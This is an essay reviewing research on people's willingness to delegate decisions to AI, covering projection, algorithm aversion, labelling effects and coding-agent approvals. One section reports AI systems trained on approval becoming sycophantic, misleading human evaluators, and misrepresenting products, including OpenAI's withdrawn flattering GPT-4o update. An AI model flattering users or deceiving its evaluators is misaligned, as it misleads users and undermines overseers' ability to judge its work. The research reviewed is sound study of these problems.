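| Delegate to the AI | 0.6² × 1.5² = 0.81 | 1.5² = 2.25 |
| Give her usual amount | 1 | 1 |
| Research the charity | cost of research | cost of research |

Ruth delegates whenever research would cost more than 0.81. She should never delegate, because giving her usual amount loses only 1, which is less than she loses by delegating. If research would cost 0.9, delegating leaves her worse off by 1.35.

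People with more unusual tastes can do better. A man who would give £17 more than average expects to lose about 1.04 by delegating, which is more than 1, so he keeps the decision and avoids the mistake. In a survey, the AI would appear to share Ruth's aims but not his, though it suits them almost equally badly.

### Predicting a chatbot's choices for money

In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia recruited 300 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Participants first made nine choices with small real stakes, such as how much to bet on a gamble, how much to share with a stranger and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They then read the instructions that a chatbot had received for making the same choices on behalf of a busy user, and predicted its average answer to each. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants didn't know this. Each prediction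 within 10% of the actual average earned 10 cents.

Participants saw none of the chatbot's answers, so its style couldn't sway them. The experiment therefore tests what people assume about a chatbot before they see its answers, not how they respond to surface cues.

When participants had 100 tokens to share with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 32. It gave 49. Their prediction covered about a fifth of the distance from the human average to the chatbot's, so r was about 0.20. This was the highest estimate across the nine problems, and the lowest was 0.08.

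The estimates slightly overstate how well participants predicted the chatbot's choices, because the formula uses distances and ignores direction. In one gamble, participants bet 32 of 100 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would bet 36, but it bet 12. They expected it to be bolder than people when it was far more cautious, yet the formula still gives an r of 0.15. In the other eight problems, the average prediction moved in the right direction.

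Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma to 0.49 in a version of the sharing problem where the stranger received double. In that version, someone who gave 10 tokens more than another participant also tended to predict about 5 tokens more from the chatbot. The researchers also asked for a prediction about sharing 200 tokens, a choice participants hadn't made themselves. Generous people again expected a generous chatbot, which suggests they weren't just repeating their own earlier answers. The amounts participants had bet on the gambles were much less closely related to these predictions.

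Experience with AI didn't clearly help. People who used it at least two days a week projected themselves onto the chatbot about as much as everyone else did, and they predicted its choices no more accurately. The data can't exclude a modest benefit, since frequent use might have lowered ρ by as much as 0.16 from a typical value of about 0.4.

In September 2025, the researchers ran the study again with 300 new participants who predicted other people's choices. On average, self-projection onto the chatbot was 87% as strong as onto people, so people seem to project onto a chatbot much as they would onto a stranger. Unlike projecting onto a chatbot, projecting onto strangers works fairly well. The new participants gave away 20 of their 100 tokens and predicted that others would give 24.

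Some self-projection may be sensible, even though it leaves Ruth's gift £15 too small. Chatbots learn from human writing, and a person who doesn't know how most people would choose has at least her own choice to go on. So a positive ρ doesn't prove faulty reasoning. The low values of r are better evidence of a mistake, because a group of people with money at stake missed the chatbot's average choice by a wide margin in every problem.

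The link to delegation is less secure than the predictions themselves. Nobody in the experiment handed over a decision, so the researchers inferred over-delegation from their theoretical model rather than observing it. GPT-4o is also an old model, which left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The researchers had it answer without writing out any reasoning first.

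They also gave the same problems to three other models of the time, and the results varied widely. GPT-4o cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 10% of the time, and the smaller GPT-4o mini 93%. With 100 tokens to share, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave nothing. In 5 of 18 comparisons with the two smaller models, participants' predictions were closer to the model's choice than to the human average. So r depends on the model as well as the person, and the estimates for GPT-4o may not hold for the models of late 2026. He, Shorrer and Xia expect self-projection to last longer. This seems right, since they estimate ρ by comparing people's predictions with their own choices, without using the chatbot's answers.

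### Better alignment, worse decisions

In the model, people who overlook most of an AI's bias can be worse off when the AI improves. Suppose Ruth's tastes are now average and her r is 0.2, about the highest value in the experiment. The AI gives £55 too much to every charity. Ruth anticipates only a fifth of this, or £11, so she expects to lose 1.1² = 1.21 by delegating. She would lose only 1 by giving her usual amount, so she doesn't delegate.

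The developer then improves the AI, and it now gives only £45 too much. Ruth expects an excess of £9 and a loss of 0.81, so she starts to delegate whenever research would cost more than 0.81. Her true loss when she delegates is 4.5² = 20.25. Before the improvement she lost at most 1, even though the AI was less well aligned in every case.

The damage comes entirely from Ruth's change of behaviour. Someone who foresaw the full bias would have used neither version, while someone who delegated equally often to both would have gained from the improvement. For Ruth, delegating is better than giving her usual amount only if the excess is below £10.

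Ruth's preferences do respond to alignment here, because she delegates to the better AI and not to the worse one. She would also rank the two versions correctly in a survey, but she misjudges whether to delegate at all. Projecting her own tastes has a similar effect because it makes every AI look closer to her. The model therefore gives more reason to doubt answers to "would you let this AI decide?" than answers to "which of these two AIs would you choose?" Comparisons between an AI and a human stranger are also doubtful, because people who overlook most of the AI's bias will think the two are more alike than they are.

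### When approval becomes the target

So far we have considered how people misjudge a fixed AI. But developers also train AI systems on people's judgments, so mistakes in those judgments can change the systems. In RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

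Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does in an idealised case. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(strength × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot includes some warm reassurance in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than the rest. At a training strength of 1, each reassuring answer becomes 2.72 times as likely relative to the others, so their share rises to

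(0.2 × 2.72) / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) ≈ 40%

At a strength of 2, the share is about 65%. The calculation does not depend on whether the reassurance helps the user, because training makes a feature more common if answers with that feature tend to score higher, whatever the reason.

The same is true of good features. If raters prefer correct answers, training makes correct answers more common. For questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger and larger pool made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. So for most questions, optimising for predicted approval made the chatbot more likely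 to correct the user's mistake.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that seemed to show something worse. People checked the work of small models before and after RLHF training, with three minutes for a question about a long story and ten for a computer program. They were not told which version had written what. They approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the trained models' answers about stories, depending on the reward model, and 14 points more of their programs. The share of correct answers barely changed. In one of the story set-ups, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it.

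Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), but the training code cut them to about 480. In at least 86% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't check the answers and could reward almost nothing except persuasive writing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

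The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that cutting long texts is common in practice and that hiding the story imitates real raters who have no time to read it.

The reply is partly fair, since many raters can't check what they read, but it makes the result depend on whether they can. If raters can't check the substance, their approval depends on presentation and training improves that, but training can improve the substance too if they are able to check it. Evaluators in the programming task could write and run their own tests, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.63 with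 each other, so approval carried a good deal of information about accuracy.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would appeal to simulated audiences. Misrepresentation, disinformation and similar faults became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone.

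Most of the increases were small, however. When real people compared pitches from one model before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. Misrepresentations appeared in 2.6% of that model's pitches after training, up from 2.3%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The largest relative increase was in the other model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. It fell in the first model's posts. These results support the claim that approval can rise without any gain in honesty more strongly than the claim that winning approval requires much dishonesty.

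The clearest case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's account, the use of these ratings and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back the model's tendency to flatter and agree. Some testers thought the new version seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But users in trials rated it more highly than the old version, although it was a worse adviser, and their ratings persuaded OpenAI to launch it. The company withdrew the update after users complained that it was obsequious.

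The complaints came from users too, who may have needed many conversations to notice a problem that didn't show in ratings of single answers. But longer use didn't put everyone off. GPT-4o kept a reputation for pleasing people even after OpenAI withdrew the update, and some users grew attached to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the model in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers when users protested. By February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

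## The view that delegation reflects attitudes to machines and to control

The shared-aims view and the appearance view both assume people are judging the particular delegate. On a third view, their willingness to delegate mostly reflects their general attitudes to machines and to control. A woman who is asked whether she would let an AI choose her father's treatment may think about what machines can do, how much say she wants to keep, or who would get the blame if things went wrong. She could answer without knowing which AI the question meant, so we would learn little from her answer about that system's values.

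Researchers can test this view by keeping the delegate the same and changing something else, such as its label or the delegator's right to overrule it. If willingness to delegate then changes, a difference in alignment can't be the reason.

### Giving up on an algorithm after it errs

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report five experiments on when people will bet on a statistical model. In the largest, 1,036 people online estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Some first made ten practice forecasts and saw their results, some saw the model's results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecast or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $1.

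The model's forecasts were off by about 4 ranks on average, and people's by about 8. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.75 among people who had seen no results and 3.36 among those who had seen both the model's results and their own. Confidence in their own forecasts was almost the same in the two groups (2.92 and 2.90), although the second group had seen themselves make errors nearly twice as large as the model's.

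Some loss of confidence was reasonable. People who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. But they also expected to get 17 right themselves, and got about 2. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't. The same drop appeared in another experiment, where people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

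Misalignment can't explain it either. The participants wanted accurate forecasts, and the model was a formula for producing them that stayed the same whether or not they had seen it err.

But Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, found no clear sign that people punished an algorithm more than an expert for bad advice. They gave 87 people ten rounds of advice on river levels, attributed to either an "algorithm" or an "expert" but containing the same numbers. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. Over the later rounds, reliance on the algorithm grew faster than reliance on the expert. The study is small. It may also matter that its participants could adjust every forecast, while Dietvorst and colleagues had asked people to accept the model's forecasts whole or not at all.

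### Having a small say

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its predictions. They told 288 people that a model's predictions of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between their own predictions and the model's unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

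In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can correct very little of a typical error of 17.5. The managers in the Amsterdam experiment restricted their workers when a conflict of interest made this worthwhile, but these participants seem to have wanted some control whether or not it protected them.

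People also wanted to be able to adjust forecasts made by humans. In a further experiment, the option to adjust raised the share of people choosing a model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's from 21% to 41%. In both cases the odds rose by a factor of about 2.6. So fewer people will probably say yes to "would you let this AI decide?" than to the same question with "if you could make small changes" added, even if both describe the same AI.

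People may also keep control because they fear blame. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. A physician who expects this reaction may refuse to delegate even to a system whose decisions she trusts.

### Preferring the algorithm

When people have no track record to look at, they often prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's. When Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a man's weight, they moved their guesses 45% of the way towards advice they thought came from an algorithm and 30% of the way towards the same advice when they thought it came from other people. The figures were 37% and 21% for predictions of where songs would place in the charts, and 38% and 26% for predictions of how attractive one stranger would find another. The researchers also asked 119 academics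 to predict the attraction result, and on average the academics expected people to favour the human advice.

The two sets of results are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, participants who hadn't seen the model's past results either preferred the model or had no clear preference. They then reused the airline task without showing anyone past results, and 88% of people tied their bonus to the model when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when it was their own. People were somewhat more confident in themselves than in a fellow participant, so studies that have people choose between an algorithm and their own judgment partly measure overconfidence.

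The preference for algorithms was also weaker among experts. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either forecasters or an algorithm, while 301 members of the public gave more weight to the algorithm. As a result, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

An algorithm's label may simply have suggested accuracy. In the airline task, the researchers described the model as sophisticated and the work of thoughtful analysts, while the human alternative was an anonymous participant. Most of the tasks also had answers the researchers could check. The attraction task didn't, but participants were still predicting someone else's taste rather than acting on their own. Someone who prefers an algorithm for these tasks could still refuse to let it make a decision that depends on her own values.

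### Medical and moral decisions

People seem warier of machines when a decision depends on the person it affects. In experiments published in 2019, people resisted medical AI even when it performed as well as a human provider. Two critics later asked whether patients rule out an AI simply because it is an AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020) that patients weigh a provider being an AI as one consideration among several, so a patient who dislikes the idea of an AI may still choose one that performs better.

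One reason for the resistance is what these researchers call uniqueness neglect, the fear that an AI will overlook what is particular to the patient. According to a summary from NYU Stern, where Bonezzi is a professor, resistance fell when the care was described as tailored to the patient and disappeared when a physician added input.

Uniqueness neglect is a fear about alignment, and it is sometimes justified. An AI that decides as the average person would is a bad delegate for someone with unusual tastes, like Ruth in the charity example. But the patients had this fear about medical AI in general, and a description was enough to reduce it. It is reasonable for patients to take the description into account if they believe it, but the makers of a badly aligned system could use the same words.

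Patients may also hold AI to a standard they don't apply to doctors. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found in experiments with 2,699 people that people resist medical AI partly because they find it hard to understand, and partly because they wrongly think they understand how human doctors decide.

People seem to object to machines as such when the decision is a moral one. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which people objected to machines making morally important decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The objection was statistically linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, and it remained when the decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray had expected people to treat morality differently from other subjects because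 moral decisions are closely tied to emotion and strong convictions.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. People expected AI moral advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones, meaning readier to harm one person if this does more good overall, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. So distrust of an AI can be a judgment about its values. But if people expect this of AI advisers in general, they will also distrust a system that would never sacrifice anyone, until they see what it decides.

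### When people prefer machines

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, help explain why some experiments find aversion and others appreciation. Both report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative figure means people favoured humans.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, had coders rate how capable AI seems at each task compared with people, and how much the task seems to need personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* puts the total at more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. People favoured AI only when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. With eight outliers removed, the averages were:

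| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

According to MIT Sloan, people prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales. But they prefer humans for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though AI does at least as well, because they want personal treatment.

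The coders rated kinds of task rather than particular AI systems, so a good and a bad diagnostic AI would have fallen in the same cell of the table. Such broad ratings can still predict whether people lean towards humans or AI, which is good evidence for the third view. But the prediction is far from exact. The researchers estimate that 80% of effects in the cell most favourable to AI lie between −0.14 and +0.67, so a new study of such a task could still find a slight preference for humans.

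Ratings of how emotional a task is were less useful. Where AI seemed more capable, average preferences did not differ significantly from neutral for either emotional or unemotional tasks, so there is reason to doubt that emotion alone explains why people object to machines making moral decisions.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found a small average difference (d = −0.21). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56% of the time. Systems labelled as robots got more negative responses than those labelled as AI assistants or "algorithms", and aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management.

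Zehnle and colleagues also found that aversion has weakened over time and is close to zero in the most recent studies. The change is clearest in what people think of AI's performance and competence. The effects they found were smaller in studies that more closely resembled real life, and they conclude that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Surveys about hypothetical delegates may therefore exaggerate how much people object to machines. Neither overall average shows whether people act on these attitudes. Qin and colleagues, for example, count both attitudes and behaviour as preferences for AI or humans.

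### The same medical advice under different labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, relabelled whole texts as Logg and colleagues had relabelled numbers. They used answers to four medical questions, about topics such as giving up smoking and having a colonoscopy. ChatGPT had drafted each answer and a physician had edited it. The researchers told some of their 2,280 participants that the author was a physician, others that it was an AI, and others that it was an AI working with a physician.

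Participants found the advice less reliable and less empathetic when they thought an AI had been involved, though no harder to understand. In the second of the two studies, with 1,230 people in the UK, they were also less willing to follow it, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Ratings were about the same whether the advice was labelled "AI" or "AI with a physician". This seems to conflict with the finding that a physician's input removed resistance to medical AI. It may matter who makes the final decision. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted a human-AI team more after being assured that humans would make the decision.

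At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About 19% saved it, whether they believed the author was a physician or an AI. Saving a link is a much smaller commitment than following medical advice, but the result suggests people may be curious about a source they rate lower.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, ran a similar preregistered experiment with 1,502 US adults in July 2025. They attributed advice to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Each participant read about three people: one who wanted to lower their cholesterol, one with chest discomfort and one thinking about freezing her eggs. For the first two, participants rated on a four-point scale whether the person should follow the advice. The average rating was 3.36 for the nurse,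 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. The AI nurse's supposed medical training made no detectable difference.

How intuitive the advice was mattered more than its source. Some participants read advice that matched common sense, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Ratings averaged 3.40 for the intuitive advice and 3.12 for the surprising advice, with a wider gap for chest discomfort than for cholesterol. By the researchers' measure, the source accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings and intuitiveness for about 5%. So attitudes to machines affected people's answers but did not dominate them. The larger effect of intuitiveness supports the appearance view, because both kinds of advice were accurate and people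 preferred the kind that sounded right.

The egg-freezing case was closest to a question of values. Some of the advice put starting a family first, some emphasised a woman's autonomy, and some was neutral. Participants gave lower ratings to the advice that favoured starting a family, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on the source. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants did not see AI advice as less politically biased than a nurse's.

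People who were more sceptical of medicine also tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation is weak and the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people could become more willing to use a medical AI because they have lost trust in doctors, even if the AI has not improved.

Both label experiments may overstate the effect on ordinary readers, who have less reason to react to a label if they skim past it. Reis and colleagues excluded people from their second study if they couldn't name the source at the end, and Landrum and colleagues removed anyone who failed a similar check.

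### What an unblinded preference can measure

In the cholesterol and chest-discomfort cases, the same advice scored 0.14 points higher when it was attributed to a nurse than when it was attributed to ChatGPT. A survey that correctly labeled actual advice from nurses and ChatGPT might find the same gap. A reader could take that gap as evidence that nurses are better aligned with patients, although the label alone would be enough to produce it. If ChatGPT's advice were 0.14 points better, the survey would show a tie.

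Within a single study, researchers can measure the label's effect and subtract it. Landrum and colleagues found that the source had about the same effect on intuitive and surprising advice. But no single correction will work for every study, because people favour AI for some tasks and humans for others, and the label's effect also depends on its wording and the year of the study. If a yearly survey found that willingness to delegate to AI had risen over ten years, the systems may have become better aligned, or people may have become less averse to machines. An unblinded comparison of a human with an AI therefore can't measure alignment by itself.

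General attitudes to machines are less likely to distort comparisons between two AI systems. If both systems have the same label, do the same task and leave the user the same control, those attitudes should affect both ratings about equally and mostly cancel out. People may still prefer the system whose answers look better.

### Caution when the AI's values are unknown

A person who doesn't know what an AI values has a good reason to keep control of decisions that depend on values. Attitudes to machines and control can therefore be reasonable, though so far they have looked like prejudices that get in the way of a good measurement.

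Suppose the woman from the start of this section needs someone to decide her father's treatment if the hospital can't reach her. She knows that her brother prefers treatment 1 unit more aggressive than she would like, and that his judgment has an error variance of 2. By the formula for a biased delegate, her expected loss with him is 1² + 2 = 3. The AI is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.5, but she doesn't know which way it is biased. She treats its bias as having a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected square of its bias is then 2² = 4, so her expected loss with the AI is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, and she should choose her brother.

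If the hospital only needed someone to read a scan, leanings wouldn't matter. The losses would be 2 for her brother and 0.5 for the AI, so she should choose the AI. She would be following the same sensible rule in both cases, but a researcher might record algorithm aversion in the first and algorithm appreciation in the second. Her choices also resemble the pattern Qin and colleagues found, in which people prefer AI when it seems capable and the decision doesn't depend on the person.

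This defence can't explain why people abandon an accurate formula for ranking states by airline passengers, or why they value permission to change a forecast by 2 percentiles almost as much as permission to change it by 10. It does better with moral decisions. Bigman and Gray found that people still objected when a machine's decision turned out well, but one good outcome is weak evidence of what the machine would do in the next case.

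Even when caution is reasonable, a refusal is poor evidence of misalignment. If the AI has no leaning, the woman's true loss from delegating would be only 0.5. If it leans 4 units in either direction, the loss would be 16.5. She gives the same answer in both cases because she can't tell them apart.

A researcher could test whether this kind of caution explains people's refusals by showing them how the AI decides a range of cases that depend on values, while keeping its label and their control the same. The woman should change her mind if she learns that the AI leans much less than she feared. Someone who objects to any machine making such decisions would still refuse.

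## Whether people delegate as they say they would

Suppose a woman says she would rather get economic forecasts from an algorithm than from an analyst, but she adjusts her own forecast by the same amount whichever one advises her. We can then infer little from her stated preference about how much she trusts them, and even less about whether she thinks they share her aims.

The three views differ on how often people should delegate as they say they would. If people's answers express a judgment about a particular delegate, as the shared-aims view holds, people should act on that judgment when they face a real decision. If the answers mostly express attitudes to machines, those attitudes may matter little once people have an actual forecast or plan in front of them. On the appearance view, people could do exactly what they say and still choose badly.

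### Preferring an adviser and using its advice

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events, received advice and could then revise their forecasts. Participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, they preferred a hybrid of the two to either one alone. How much the advice persuaded them depended on how far it was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was relative to them, not on any of these preferences.

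*The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two further forecasting experiments, in which participants had to choose an adviser themselves before seeing any advice. They again tended to choose hybrids, but the source they chose made no difference to how they revised their forecasts. Charging for advice made people ask for it more selectively, and their accuracy improved more when they did ask.

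Asking for advice can be a sign that someone won't use it much. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* analyses a randomised trial of algorithmic advice on choosing prescription drug insurance. The people the researchers expected to respond most to the advice were less likely to want it.

Harvey and De Baets tested whether this gap between preferring advice and using it explains why studies of algorithmic forecasts disagree. In studies where people forecast from a set of clues, as in the airline task, they preferred algorithms until they saw how the forecasts had turned out, and then preferred human judgment. Studies where people extended a series of past figures found the reverse. But the clue studies had asked people what they preferred, while the series studies had measured how much they used the advice. When Harvey and De Baets asked for preferences in a series task, the conflict disappeared.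 So seeing an algorithm's results may make people like it less but use it more. Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis can't show this because it counts both responses as "preference".

Harvey and De Baets also found that telling people how accurate each kind of forecast was could remove the effect of seeing results. This suggests that some of the preferences were based on guesses about accuracy, which better information could replace.

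People can also trust one adviser more than another without clearly acting differently after talking to it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

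This is weaker evidence against trust ratings than it looks. When human advisers and the chatbot suggested an amount, both averaged about £36, so trusting one more than the other wouldn't have made donations differ much. The chatbot also endorsed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people have little reason to change their minds when an adviser agrees with them.

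The trust ratings are still a poor guide to alignment. When the researchers asked the same model for its decision outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. A participant who let the model decide without discussing it first might have given away far more than she wanted.

### Learning from an adviser's record

If behaviour is more informative than stated preference, it matters whether people rely more on better advisers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People quickly formed an opinion of an adviser's quality, and that opinion fell more easily than it rose. An adviser with a mixed record may therefore get a worse reputation than its average performance deserves.

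So people do learn about advisers, but what they learn may not help them spot bad advice. *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* (Daschner and Obermaier, 2025) reports two online experiments on business forecasts. In the first, some participants saw how good earlier advice had been, which made them use later advice more, including relatively bad advice. In the second, ranges replaced single figures. This seemed to help people rely less on bad advice, but the benefit shrank as the ranges became less informative.

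Relying on an adviser's record is reasonable if people have no way to tell its bad advice from its good advice. But a good record in forecasting sales is evidence of accuracy, not of alignment.

### Handing over decisions for money

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people delegate to the AI that would choose most as they would. Their 267 participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI that might choose for them. Next they had to delegate to one of two Claude Opus 4.5 agents, one that would see their 13 choices and one that would see their instructions. The chosen agent's decisions could determine a participant's bonus. Participants then made their own choices in 13 new pairs, and the researchers counted how often each agent picked the same lottery.

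Most of these choices depend on a person's taste for risk, so the share of matching choices roughly measures alignment. The agent that saw past choices matched the participant's choice 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent with written instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the participant.

Participants mostly acted on their beliefs. When asked afterwards how well each agent would do, 82% expected the one they had chosen to do at least as well as the other. Some may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choice. But the beliefs were often wrong. Excluding people for whom the agents tied, 56% had chosen the agent that matched them better, which is not clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

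The 56% may understate how well people chose. The two agents disagreed on only about three out of 13 lotteries, so one or two lotteries could decide which agent did better. Even someone who understood both agents perfectly would sometimes have picked the one that did worse. The group averages depend less on luck. On average, people who chose the agent with their written instructions thought it was the better match, but it was the worse one. So people's behaviour can agree with what they say they believe even when neither is a good guide to alignment.

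In other paid experiments, people's reasons for delegating had little to do with the delegate's aims. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), 300 participants in Germany acted as firms competing in pairs. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal, and paid at most 4. If both charged 4, each earned 30 × 4 = 120, but a firm that cut its price to 3 while its rival stayed at 4 earned 60 × 3 = 180 in that round.

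Two hundred participants could use a pricing algorithm. It charged 4 as long as both firms did, and after a price cut it charged 1 in the next round. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the game and on how much control they kept. More people adopted it when they could override its prices than when they had to hand over pricing for a whole game, the same pattern Dietvorst and colleagues had found for adjustable forecasts. In both groups, adoption fell over the five games.

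Adoption fell even though the algorithm was no less aligned with participants. The algorithm did not change between the first game and the last, and it had learned to maximise profit, which was also what earned participants money. But a participant who kept control could undercut a rival charging 4, and this undercutting discouraged others from using the algorithm.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) kept the AI's ability the same and changed only its role. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each person played one game in which the AI suggested trades they could change or ignore, one in which it commented on trades they had drafted, and one in which it could trade on their behalf. Of the players, 44% liked the game with suggestions best and 19% liked the game with delegation best. Yet the game with delegation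 was the only one in which groups earned significantly more than they would have without AI. The AI's proposals were better for the group in all three games, but players often changed or rejected them when they could.

This resembles the drop Park and colleagues found between consulting an AI and letting it act. But the players may have been right about their own interests. There was only suggestive evidence that delegating helped the person delegating, while players who traded without the AI earned 21.6% more when others delegated, so much of the benefit may have gone to other people. And since the underlying AI was the same in every game, the preference for suggestions isn't evidence that one version was better aligned than another.

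### What users let coding agents do

These experiments lasted for a few games at most. Records from Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs software, show what people do over hundreds of sessions on their own projects. Until August 2026, it asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for problems.

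Users may have come to trust the agent more, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes that some people may have wanted fewer requests all along and taken a while to change the setting. People who disliked the agent also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who remained. And most users were writing software, which they can often check by running it. They might not let an agent make a decision that is harder to check, such as choosing a parent's medical treatment.

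The agent's longest stretches of work without stopping (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic released new models during this time, but the increase was smooth across releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may also have been growing more confident or attempting larger tasks.

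Some of what looks like trust is habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of sessions started with the requests switched off. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests.

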